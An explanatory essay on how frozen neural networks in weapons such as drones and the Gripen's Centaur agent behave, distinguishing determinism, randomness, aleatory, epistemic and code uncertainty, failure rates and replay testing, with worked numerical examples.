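# Deterministic but unforeseeable: how frozen neural networks behave in weapons

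## Frozen neural networks in weapons and the words for uncertainty

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many multiplications and additions. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, and the output might be scores for "tank", "lorry" and "nothing of interest". Armed forces now put such networks into drones and are trying them in fighter aircraft, mostly to recognise targets and sometimes to steer. Engineers usually finish adjusting the network before it is used in flight, and from then on it does the same arithmetic every time.

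A frozen neural network, whose internal numbers no longer change, will normally give the same answer each time it receives the same image. Its builders may still have no idea how it will respond to an image unlike any they used, even though they can read every one of those numbers. Writers on weapons often use "unpredictable" both for this uncertainty and for real randomness. The two have different causes, and a test or rule that deals with one may do nothing about the other.

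### Weights, training and inference

The adjustable numbers in a network are its weights. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain for military readers how the weights get their values. An engineer chooses a template, meaning the general shape of the calculation, and a learning algorithm then tunes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. For a target recogniser, a model that takes sensor data and outputs what an object is and where it is, the examples are images on which people have marked the objects. During training, the algorithm runs the network on some images, measures how far the outputs are from the marked answers, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Inference follows training, and in it the network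 takes a new image and outputs an answer without changing its weights.

A controller is a model that takes the state of a vehicle or weapon and outputs steering or other commands, many times a second. Engineers often train controllers by reinforcement learning. The algorithm tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts the weights towards those that earn a higher score, without being given correct answers. Such a controller need not keep learning in flight, though the name leads some readers to suppose that it does. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2019) describes the same two phases for reinforcement learning as for other machine learning: the system builds a strategy by trial and error during training, then applies it once deployed.

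Training involves chance, because the weights usually start at random values and the algorithm usually takes the examples in random order. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, list this partly random search as one reason engineers are unsure what a network will do. Two training runs on the same images can produce networks that disagree about an unusual picture. This randomness ends once the weights are final.

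### Frozen networks and learning in use

A frozen network has weights that are fixed before deployment and do not change in use. A network that learns in use keeps changing its weights in response to data it receives in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes the same distinction, calling the first kind "learned AI" and the second "learning AI". It describes learned AI as fixed and deterministic. A manufacturer may record data in service, retrain the network on the ground and send out an update, but every new version has to go through safety assurance again. Learning AI has no finished version to approve, so the regulator would have to assure the learning process itself, which the FAA still treats as a research topic.

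Neural networks in weapons are almost certainly normally frozen too, though the evidence is indirect. Stadelmann and colleagues write that the vast majority of deployed machine-learning systems do not keep learning. The ICRC found the same of most civilian applications, because training a system while it is in use leads to more errors and failures. It gave the example of a chatbot that learned from the public and was soon expressing extremist views. Neither work is a survey of weapon software, and there seems to be no public survey.

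The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the other side's sensors stop recognising them. A software update fixes the problem, perhaps within hours, but military lawyers worry about how often an update needs a new legal review. A weapon updated on that schedule carries a frozen network on each flight, but the network changes from week to week, and test results for the old network may not hold for the new one.

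A one-way attack drone also has a practical obstacle to learning in use. It reaches its target only once, and nobody tells the software whether the object really was a tank, so the software has no correct answer to learn from.

As a drone closes in, its tracking software may update its stored picture of the target from frame to frame while the neural network's weights stay the same. Whether to call that learning is partly a matter of taste, but it involves no randomness. Software that changes by a fixed rule reaches the same final state if it starts from the same point and receives the same data.

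### Deterministic, stochastic, aleatory, epistemic, foreseeable

A system is *deterministic* if it always gives the same output for the same complete input and internal state. A pocket calculator is deterministic, but two identical calculators may show different numbers when someone presses "memory recall", because different numbers were stored in them earlier. That stored number is part of the calculator's internal state. A drone's tracker also has a memory, so two flights may end differently even if the tracker receives the same last image in both, without any chance being involved.

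A system is *stochastic* if it can give different outputs for the same complete input and state, because chance enters the computation. A lottery machine that blows numbered balls around a drum is stochastic because pressing the same button with the same balls inside can produce different winning numbers.

The next two words describe what people do not know. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from chance variation, and more knowledge of the system as described would not remove it. The standard example is the next throw of a fair die, which nobody can predict better by watching ten thousand earlier throws. A physicist with a high-speed camera might predict it better, but only by using a fuller description of the throw. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data, testing or analysis could in principle reduce it. An example is not knowing how many coins are in a sealed jar,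 since the number is already settled and anyone who opens the jar can count them. Not knowing what a fixed program will output for an input on which nobody has yet run it, sometimes called code uncertainty, is also epistemic.

Unlike the earlier terms, *foreseeable* depends on who is looking. An event is foreseeable if the people responsible could anticipate it with the tests and analysis available to them. For example, a driver with a tide table can foresee that the tide will cover a causeway at four o'clock, but people who lived before anyone could calculate tides could not have, even though the tides followed the same physical laws.

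A deterministic process can still be unforeseeable. One example is a pseudo-random number generator, the routine that computers use to imitate chance. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, divides by 16 and keeps the remainder. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on, and returns to 7 after sixteen steps. No step involves chance, so anyone who has the rule and the starting number can write out the whole sequence in advance, but someone who sees only the numbers will struggle to guess the next one. Serious generators use far larger numbers, and cryptographers design some of them so that nobody without the starting number can feasibly predict the output, even if they know the rule.

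A stochastic process can also be foreseeable. A roulette wheel is stochastic for all practical purposes, yet a casino can foresee its takings over a million spins quite closely.

A frozen network resembles the generator, but the missing information is different. An outsider cannot predict the generator without the starting number. The network's engineers have the program and all the weights, but they cannot predict its output because the input has not arrived yet. For a large network, there is usually no quicker way to get an exact answer than to run it, and the engineers cannot run it on every possible input in advance. Even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take about 10 to the power of 24,082 different forms.

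Percentages cause much confusion here. A recogniser that labels an image "89% stop sign" (the figure is the ICRC's) gives that image 89% on every run, because the percentage is just another output. An accuracy rate does involve chance, but the chance lies in which inputs the program receives. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is right about 95% of image patches and has to judge objects that fill up to 30 patches each. For an object with all 30, the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%, if the errors are independent. If the system runs 30 times on a single patch, however, it will be right every time or wrong every time, because the 5% error rate reflects differences among patches. Stadelmann and colleagues still call such models "stochastic", meaning that the models come out of statistics and output what is likely, but a model can be stochastic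 in this sense and also deterministic.

Weapons without software can also have unforeseeable effects. The ICRC gives the example of an anti-personnel landmine, which goes off whenever enough weight presses on it. Its mechanism is highly predictable, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. A neural recogniser has the same problem, and it is also harder to predict when the circumstances are known. An engineer who knows exactly what scene it will encounter may still have to run the network to find out how it will respond, whereas a soldier who knew exactly who would walk past the mine would know what it would do.

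### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2. Suppose they are readings from two sensors, and that both lay between 0 and 1 in every training example. The network computes two intermediate values and then a score:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

score = 2·h1 − 3·h2 − 0.5

The "max" replaces any negative number with zero, a step that many real networks use too. A positive score means "target".

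When x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2, h1 is 0.4. The sum inside h2 is −0.2, so h2 is 0. The score is 2 × 0.4 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.3, a weak "target", and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same score. The table shows four more inputs.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | target |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.1 | not a target |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | target |
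| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | not a target |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | target |

The last two rows are novel inputs, meaning inputs unlike those used to train and test the model. A sensor pointed at a fire might give a reading of 3 on a scale that should stop at 1, and a badly calibrated sensor might give a reading of −1. The score for (3, −1) is 4.5 every time. No input within the training range can score more than 1.5, so anyone who takes the score as a measure of confidence will read this as the surest detection the network has ever made. Nobody specified this result. It follows from h1, which cannot exceed 1 within the training range but has no upper limit outside it. The network classifies the neighbouring input (3, 0) as "not a target", so large readings of x1 do not always produce a detection.

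More examples from the training range would not have given a warning, because another network can match this one on every input in that range and give the opposite answer outside it. Such a network could add a third intermediate value, h3 = max(0, x1 − 1), and subtract 3·h3 from the score. As long as x1 stays between 0 and 1, h3 is zero and the two networks agree. At (3, −1), however, h3 is 2 and the score drops from 4.5 to −1.5, which means "not a target". Training would not determine the coefficient 3 either. Since h3 is zero on every training example, the coefficient has no effect on the error, which therefore gives the algorithm no basis for changing it from its starting value.

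When a real image is unfamiliar to a network, the cause is usually a new combination, such as a familiar vehicle under an unfamiliar net or at an angle that no training image showed. The cause is seldom a number that is too big, because a camera can only report brightness within its scale. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a curve fitted through eleven points that lie close to the parabola y = x². The fitted curve follows the parabola well where the points are close together but strays from it across a wide gap between two points. They note that a more flexible function, such as a deep neural network, could swing wildly in the gap while still passing through both points.

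The toy network is easy to check because it has so few numbers. The FAA describes the usual case as a network with thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic that no engineer can trace back to a requirement, and many image recognisers have millions of weights. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, contrasts machine learning with the older air-defence systems Aegis and Patriot, which run on hand-written if-then rules, so that a given input produces a given output and engineers can trace why. ARI adds that modern machine-learning systems do not work this way. This is half right about frozen networks, because engineers can no longer trace the reason for an output through hand-written rules, but a given input still produces a given output.

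### Where frozen networks sit in current weapons

Many autonomous weapons contain no neural network. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines them as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and notes that they don't have to use machine learning. Mines meet this definition. But *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports that a growing number of deployed systems use machine learning, including uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines. The networks mainly recognise targets, guide weapons over the last stretch to a target, and fly the aircraft.

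The best-known recent case of target recognition is a Russian Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) and *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (Meduza, 2026) both summarise a *New York Times* investigation, so they count as one account. The drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run trained networks on board. The device is not sold in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). Investigators found object-recognition software in the wreckage, unencrypted and still readable (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*).

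Readable software helps an investigator, but only up to a point. With the weights and a similar computer, a laboratory could run a replay test, repeatedly feeding recorded inputs to the same software and hardware and comparing the outputs. This would show whether the system gives the same output each time it receives the same input. To learn why it selected that spot in Zaporizhzhia, the laboratory would also need the drone's camera images from that day, or something very close to them.

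Terminal guidance needs less computing power than finding and classifying targets. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute, describes how it works. An operator picks an object on the screen, and the onboard system then holds the drone on course to it, even if the object moves and jamming cuts the radio link. A credit-card-sized computer in the class of the Raspberry Pi 4 can do this, while finding and classifying targets requires a stronger one, such as the Jetson Orin. AIN adds that even if the algorithms were wrong a quarter of the time, the number of cheap drones would make up for it. An attacker who reasons this way has little cause to worry about novel inputs, even though the resulting errors could endanger people on the ground.

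The clearest public example in flight control is a trial, not a weapon in service. Saab (2025) announced that its Gripen E fighter had handed control to Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, on three flights, the first on 28 May 2025. Centaur flew manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight, on 3 June, the opponent was a crewed Gripen D and the missiles were simulated, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. According to Helsing's website, as cited in GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*, Centaur was trained with reinforcement learning, but this does not establish whether anything in it changes during a flight.

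The makers of these systems have apparently not published the information that would settle such questions: the networks' design and weights, the images or simulated fights used to train them, and whether the software repeats its outputs exactly on the onboard hardware. Saab and Helsing presumably know the answers for Centaur, and the Ukrainian investigators may know some of them for the Molniya. Anyone else who calls these networks frozen is inferring it from how engineers generally build such systems, which is a good reason to expect it but not confirmation.

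## Stating exactly what is uncertain

Suppose an engineer tells the officer who has to approve a drone that its target recogniser is unpredictable. The officer cannot do much with this warning until she knows what the engineer is unsure about. It could be any of these:

- Input: which image will the camera deliver?
- Output: what will the frozen network return for that image?
- Correctness: is that answer right?
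- Repetition: would a second run on the same image agree with the first?

Anyone who has the weights of the small two-sensor network can calculate that readings of 3 and −1 score 4.5 on every run. But the calculation does not show whether the sensors will ever give those readings, or whether a tank will be in front of them if they do.

Uncertainty about the input is largely aleatory, because cloud, dust and the angle of approach vary from flight to flight in ways that planners cannot forecast. Part of it is epistemic, because planners may not know how often the enemy puts netting over vehicles but could find out through reconnaissance. An enemy who has studied the recogniser may also choose netting to fool it, which neither term describes well. Rueß and Burton also consider conditions that nobody thought of when writing the specification, and call the resulting gaps "ontological".

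Uncertainty about the output is epistemic, since running the network on the image removes it. Uncertainty about whether the output is correct can be epistemic or aleatory. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) illustrates the difference with two images. The first is a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 4. No amount of training would reveal which the writer meant, so the paper classes this uncertainty as aleatory. The second is the Roman numeral for four. A person reads it easily, but a network trained without Roman numerals may not, and that uncertainty is epistemic. Both problems can arise for a drone. If a vehicle is only ten pixels wide, any observer may be unable to tell whether it is a tank or a tractor. The network may also fail to recognise a tank under an unfamiliar net, even when a soldier could easily identify it.

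A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so there is no uncertainty about whether a result will repeat. If the computation involves chance, the result of the next run is uncertain in the aleatory sense, meaning that the uncertainty comes from randomness. Whether a particular drone's software is deterministic is uncertain in the epistemic sense, meaning that we lack the knowledge, until someone runs a replay test.

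Rueß and Burton list many of these sources of uncertainty separately, then conclude that an AI system is "uncertain and largely unpredictable". That may be a fair judgment of the whole engineering job, but the officer can't tell from it whether to ask for a weather forecast, more test images, a better camera or a replay test.

### What machine-learning researchers mean by epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a coin toss and epistemic uncertainty with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, which a dictionary would answer.

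Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute the lack of knowledge to the learning algorithm. It searches a family of functions for the one with the lowest average error over all the inputs it might meet. It has only the training examples, so the function it picks is probably not the best in the family. They call the gap between the chosen function and the best one approximation uncertainty. The best function in the family may also fall short of the best possible predictor of any kind, a gap they call model uncertainty. Both kinds of uncertainty are epistemic. Any doubt that would remain even with the best possible predictor, as with the scrawled digit, is aleatory. They write that deep networks are so flexible that model uncertainty almost disappears, but that approximation uncertainty tends to be high, especially where data are sparse.

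They describe a simple way to picture this, called version space learning, in which the algorithm keeps every function that gets all the training examples right. The examples settle the answer for a new input only if all of these functions agree on it. The algorithm would keep both the two-sensor network and its rival with the extra term h3, which disagree about (3, −1), so the training examples don't settle the answer there.

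Unlike the learning algorithm, the officer is dealing with a single network, which the engineers have already chosen and loaded into the drone. If they chose the original one, its score at (3, −1) is 4.5 and the drone will return "target". The existence of a rival network is a reason to doubt that this answer is correct, but it doesn't change what the drone will return.

The mismatch is easy to see in the formula that researchers commonly use to divide the two kinds, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives as:

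H(y | x) = H(y | x, θ) + I(y; θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer y for an input x. The aleatory part, H(y | x, θ), is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew the weights θ. The epistemic part, I(y; θ), is how much knowing the weights would reduce the total, on average. Suppose two networks are equally plausible. If both give "tank" a probability of 50%, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatory. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic, because knowing which network is right would determine the answer.

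Once engineers have fixed the weights and know them, only one network is left, so the epistemic term is zero for every image, including those on which nobody has run the network. An officer who relied on this figure would conclude that the engineers had nothing left to find out.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) makes a similar point about the learner, that one which commits to a single function and outputs a single set of probabilities cannot express epistemic uncertainty. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the vocabulary of physicists and machine-learning researchers, machine-learning researchers usually mean by epistemic uncertainty the uncertainty about the parameters after training, which more training data would reduce. But more training data would produce a different network, and would not show what the network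 already in the drone will do.

### Code uncertainty

Statisticians who work with large scientific simulations have a term that fits better, "code uncertainty." *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) uses it for the uncertainty that an analyst has to acknowledge about a program's output when nobody can run the program on every input of interest. A program that models groundwater flow, for example, may take hours to run once. Although such a program is deterministic and its developers have all of its code, the paper argues that it is "not realistic" to treat the output as known before anyone has run the program. UQ4Covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* reprints the passage.

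It can be reasonable to put a probability on something already settled. For example, someone who knows how to calculate pi but has not yet worked out its thousandth digit could reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance. O'Hagan (2004) defends such probabilities in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* on the ground that Bayesian statistics uses probability for lack of knowledge as well as for chance.

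His tutorial also explains how to reduce code uncertainty without running the program on every input. The analyst runs it on a modest number of inputs and fits an emulator, a statistical approximation that gives a likely output and a margin of error for every other input. At inputs the analyst has already run, the margin is zero. In O'Hagan's illustration, the program computes a simple curve. The margin is wide after two runs, but after five it almost disappears between the points, though it still widens quickly beyond the outermost ones. A few hundred runs can often replace hundreds of thousands.

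The saving depends on smoothness, meaning that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. O'Hagan warns that many programs are not smooth, for example because they switch between equations. Neural networks can be even less smooth. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a film review that a text classifier correctly labelled negative, but labelled positive after a single "this" was changed to "that". Rueß and Burton mention attacks that fool an image network by altering one pixel. Emulators also benefit from the fact that most simulations respond strongly to only a few of their inputs. O'Hagan notes that 200 runs cover 25 inputs very thinly but may be plenty if only five of them matter. But an image recogniser takes thousands of pixels as input, and the ones that matter change from picture to picture. So the idea of code uncertainty applies to frozen networks more easily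 than the method for reducing it does.

A recogniser usually takes a fraction of a second to run, so engineers can easily remove code uncertainty about any image they have by running the recogniser on it. Code uncertainty remains for the images they don't have, so people easily confuse it with uncertainty about the input.

Kennedy and O'Hagan distinguish both from model inadequacy, the gap between a program's output and the real world even when the inputs are right. Running a recogniser on a picture of a tractor removes all the code uncertainty about that picture, but if it returns "tank", the model inadequacy remains.

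### What a score of 0.9 means

The last step in many recognisers is a formula called softmax, which turns raw scores into numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For example, raw scores of 3 for "tank", 0.5 for "lorry" and −0.5 for "nothing of interest" give powers of about 20.1, 1.6 and 0.6. These add up to 22.3, so the final scores are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The software then outputs the label with the highest score, and no step in this procedure is random.

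A program could instead pick its label at random, with a 7% chance of picking "lorry". Chatbots often choose words in roughly this way, and people who know that may assume that recognisers do too.

The phrase "probabilistic model" can describe a model whether or not its predictions are deterministic. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* describes most machine learning as probabilistic, including models whose predictions are deterministic. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, a "deterministic agent" outputs only a label, while a "probabilistic agent" outputs a set of probabilities. By that definition, a recogniser that displays only a label would become probabilistic if its makers displayed the percentages, even if they changed nothing else.

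Some networks do use random numbers when they process an input. Weiss and Tonella describe Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with randomly chosen parts switched off to see how much the answers vary. They contrast both with ordinary "point-prediction" networks and report that networks with probabilistic weights are still not widely used. Someone who hears that a weapon contains a probabilistic model should therefore ask whether the software draws random numbers after the image arrives.

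A score of 0.9 can still work as a probability if the recogniser is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the images with that score are labelled correctly. Somebody has to check this for a given collection of images, and it may not hold for a different one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong, one labelled "typewriter keyboard" at 83.14% and the other "stone wall" at 87.63%. Weiss and Tonella, comparing ways of measuring a network's uncertainty, list the softmax score as fast and simple but "misleading".

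Even a well-calibrated score does not separate chance from ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. Someone who knows the coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, also gives heads a probability of 1/2, because that is the average of all those biases. A score of 0.5 for "tank" could likewise come from a blurred shape of a kind that turns out to be a tank half the time, or from a sharp picture of an object that was not in the network's training data. A better camera might help with the blur but would do little to help the network classify the unfamiliar object.

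### How a deterministic program can have a failure rate

In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain that engineers give a program a probability of failure, even though it does the same thing every time, because nobody knows which inputs will come next or where the faults are. A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, given the same internal state and timing, until somebody removes the fault. But users run into these faults at unpredictable moments. Engineers call such failures "systematic" to distinguish them from those of a component that wears out. Littlewood and Strigini find the term somewhat misleading, because it describes how a fault produces a failure but not when the failure will happen.

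Suppose a drone meets one of 1,000 equally likely scenes on each flight, and its recogniser always misreads the same 45. The probability of a misreading on the next flight is 4.5%. As with the inspection system's image patches, the only uncertainty is which scene will come up. Anyone who knew the scene before take-off could run the network on it and find out whether it would be misread.

This matters when many flights use the same software. Over twenty flights with independently drawn scenes, the probability of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 60%. If twenty identical drones instead receive the same image of one scene, there is a 95.5% chance that none of them misreads it and a 4.5% chance that all twenty do. The average number of misreadings is 0.9 in both cases, but in the second a commander who plans for one misreading in a salvo may get twenty. If the drones' errors were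 independent, the chance of all twenty misreading the scene would be about 1 in 10²⁷. Real drones would see the scene from slightly different positions, so their chance of all misreading it lies somewhere between these extremes, and the 4.5% error rate alone is not enough to work out where.

The rate is usually uncertain too. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, treat failure on a randomly chosen demand as aleatory and ignorance of the failure probability as epistemic. A tester who tries 100 of the 1,000 scenes at random will usually estimate a misreading rate between 1% and 8%. Testing more scenes would narrow that range. But even if she tested all 1,000 and found a rate of exactly 4.5%, she could not predict what would happen on the next flight without knowing the scene.

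Some fixed faults are extremely hard to meet. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reproduces figures for nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would show itself roughly once in 5,000 years of running. He also stresses that a reliability figure belongs to a program in a particular environment. Suppose the 1,000 scenes divide like this:

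| Scenes | Number | Always misread | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With snow | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Without snow | 900 | 15 | 1.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% |

If the drone moves to a front where 60% of the scenes have snow, its failure rate becomes 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 1.7%, or about 18.7%. In a summer with no snow, the same drone with the same weights fails 1.7% of the time.

Not everyone accepts failure rates for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, note that IEC 61508, a general safety standard, accepts these statistical techniques, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, rejects them. Their main objection is that the calculations assume the same probability of success on every run. They describe a program that works 65,535 times in a row, then fails on the next run when its counter returns to zero. Another program, which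 mishandles 29 February, would have run for 35,040 hours without failure if started on 1 March 2016, then failed on 29 February 2020.

These examples are a good reason to distrust a rate estimated from a long record of success. They don't refute Littlewood and Strigini's basic point, since both programs contain fixed faults that cause failures only under certain conditions. How far the examples apply to a weapon depends on its software. A recogniser that treats each image separately has no counter to overflow, but a tracker or controller that stores data from earlier frames could have a problem of that sort. The objection that conditions change applies to all of these systems, and probably more strongly in war than in civil aviation, because the enemy is trying to change the conditions.

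### Whether the labels depend on the description

A deeper objection is that the labels "aleatory" and "epistemic" depend on the modeller and do not name two kinds of uncertainty in the world. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on engineering risk, defines an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, and as aleatory otherwise. The same uncertainty can therefore change its label when someone else does the modelling. The paper still treats the distinction as useful in practice.

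Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree that the labels depend on the setting, and give an example in which two classes of object overlap on one measurement but separate completely when the learner has a second. Suppose a painted decoy and a real tank look identical to a daylight camera. For a recogniser that has only this camera, the uncertainty is aleatory, because no number of extra daylight pictures would help. A thermal camera might show which one has a warm engine, and the same uncertainty then looks like a lack of information. However, a recogniser with more inputs is harder to train and needs more data.

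Even whether a program counts as random can depend on how it is described. *Emulators for stochastic simulation codes* (2014) notes that a deterministic program gives varying outputs for the same settings if some of its inputs are outside the user's control. Conversely, O'Hagan observes that a stochastic simulator becomes deterministic if one counts the starting number of its random-number generator as an input. *Cases for the nugget in modeling computer experiments* (2010) argues that some deterministic functions "really are better treated as nondeterministic". One of its examples is a program that settles on a poor solution about a tenth of the time because of a bad starting point. A statistician who wants the true solution would do better to smooth over those outputs than to fit a curve through every one.

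The objection holds for the input and for correctness, where the label does depend on who has the forecast or the thermal camera, but it is much weaker for repetition. Once the parties have written down everything that counts as the input and the internal state (the pixels, the tracker's memory, any random starting number), whether two runs agree is a matter of fact. The objection also fails for uncertainty about the output, because running a frozen network settles what it returns, even if a statistician finds it convenient to model the network as random. A claim of determinism should therefore specify what is held fixed. A laboratory can test whether a system is "deterministic given the image and the tracker's memory", but calling it only "deterministic" leaves people to argue about what was left out.

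More recent critics object to how machine-learning researchers use the two words. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) calls the discussion incoherent because researchers use two words for more than two quantities. It finds "aleatoric" alone used for the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training data, the spread in the training data, the spread in the evaluation data, and the average uncertainty of the predictions once the weights are known. These quantities generally differ, though they can coincide in special cases. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites two 2024 studies that question whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate cleanly in large models, and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports a proposal to replace the pair with a spectrum.

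Engineers face a similar difficulty with wind on a building, an example from *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026). The wind varies by chance, but engineers know its statistics only from past measurements, so their description of that variation is itself uncertain.

Bickford Smith and colleagues start from the decision instead. Their method assigns a loss to each outcome of each possible action, picks the action with the lowest expected loss, and uses that loss as the measure of uncertainty. Suppose a commander believes with probability 0.9 that an object is a tank. If she assigns a loss of 50 to hitting something else and 1 to sparing a tank, striking has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5 and holding fire has one of 0.9, so she holds fire and her uncertainty is 0.9. A second commander, who assigns a loss of only 2 to a wrong strike,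 would strike, with an uncertainty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The two hold the same belief, but their uncertainty differs because they assign different losses to a wrong strike. This method is clearer than arguing over labels, but it depends entirely on whether 0.9 is a sound belief. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that an action can be optimal by this method and still turn out badly if the belief does not match reality.

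The criticisms from 2024 to 2026 are mostly about splitting a prediction's uncertainty into two amounts. They give no reason to think that a frozen network's output is random, and an officer can ask all four of her questions without splitting the uncertainty.

### Determinism and predictability in philosophy

Philosophers of science similarly distinguish determinism, which is a property of laws or theories, from predictability, which also depends on who is predicting and what they can find out. Bishop, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, mentions a count of at least ninety varieties of determinism, but says that for physical laws there is a criterion that can be applied to the equations themselves, without making a forecast. Bishop (2003), in *On Separating Predictability and Determinism*, is among those who have argued that someone inside a deterministic world may be unable to predict what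 happens there. Patrick Suppes, in *The transcendental character of determinism*, complains that people, including philosophers, often talk as if a deterministic theory made everything it covers completely predictable.

Suppes also wrote that "Phenomena that we cannot predict must be judged random," a sentence Eagle places at the head of a paper on randomness. This is compatible with his other position, though the two seem to conflict. If "random" just means unpredictable, a deterministic process can be random, and so can a frozen network's response to a novel input. A writer on weapons who calls that response random may therefore be using the word in an accepted sense, but most readers will take it to mean that a second run could turn out differently, which does not follow from unpredictability.

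Werndl's *Determinism and Indeterminism* discusses results showing that a deterministic model and an indeterministic one can be observationally equivalent, so choosing between them requires indirect evidence. An investigator working from flight logs can face the same difficulty. If a drone treated two similar scenes differently, the cause could be a random number in the software or an unrecorded difference between the images. But an engineer who has the drone's computer can run a replay test, which a physicist studying the universe cannot do.

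## Finding and measuring randomness in the software

A replay test can easily miss randomness if the engineer does not know where it might arise. Designers add some of it on purpose, usually with a random-number generator. The rest is a by-product of how computers speed up arithmetic, and the network's designers may not know about it.

The amount of by-product randomness depends heavily on the weapon's computer, because most of it comes from graphics processors (GPUs), which do a great many calculations at once. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukrainian defence intelligence has found the Jetson Orin in another Russian strike drone, the V2U. Western firms including Helsing and Skydio also use Jetson boards, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. A Jetson combines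 a GPU with an ordinary processor (CPU), while a Raspberry Pi, which is powerful enough for terminal guidance, normally runs networks on its CPU.

### Chance added on purpose

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a controller to output a probability distribution over commands instead of a single command. For a rudder, the network might output a mean of 4 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the software then draws the actual angle from a bell curve with those values. Random draws let the controller try different commands during training but usually serve little purpose in flight, so engineers tend to send the mean to the rudder, which makes the controller deterministic. If they forgot to switch off the draws, about one command in twenty would be more than 2 degrees off the mean. The same weights can give a stochastic or a deterministic controller depending on one setting,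 which is worth checking.

Randomness can also help a weapon against an opponent who is trying to predict it. Suppose a drone can approach a ship from the north or the south, and the crew can concentrate its defences on only one side. The table gives the drone's chance of getting through.

| | Crew defends north | Crew defends south |
|---|---|---|
| Drone comes from north | 20% | 60% |
| Drone comes from south | 80% | 20% |

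If the drone always comes from the same side, a crew that has studied earlier attacks will defend that side, and the drone will get through 20% of the time. If it instead picks north with probability 0.6 and south with probability 0.4, the drone's chance is 44% whichever side the crew defends. This is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% if the crew defends north, and 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% if it defends south. Game theorists call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy, and no other mixture guarantees the drone a better chance.

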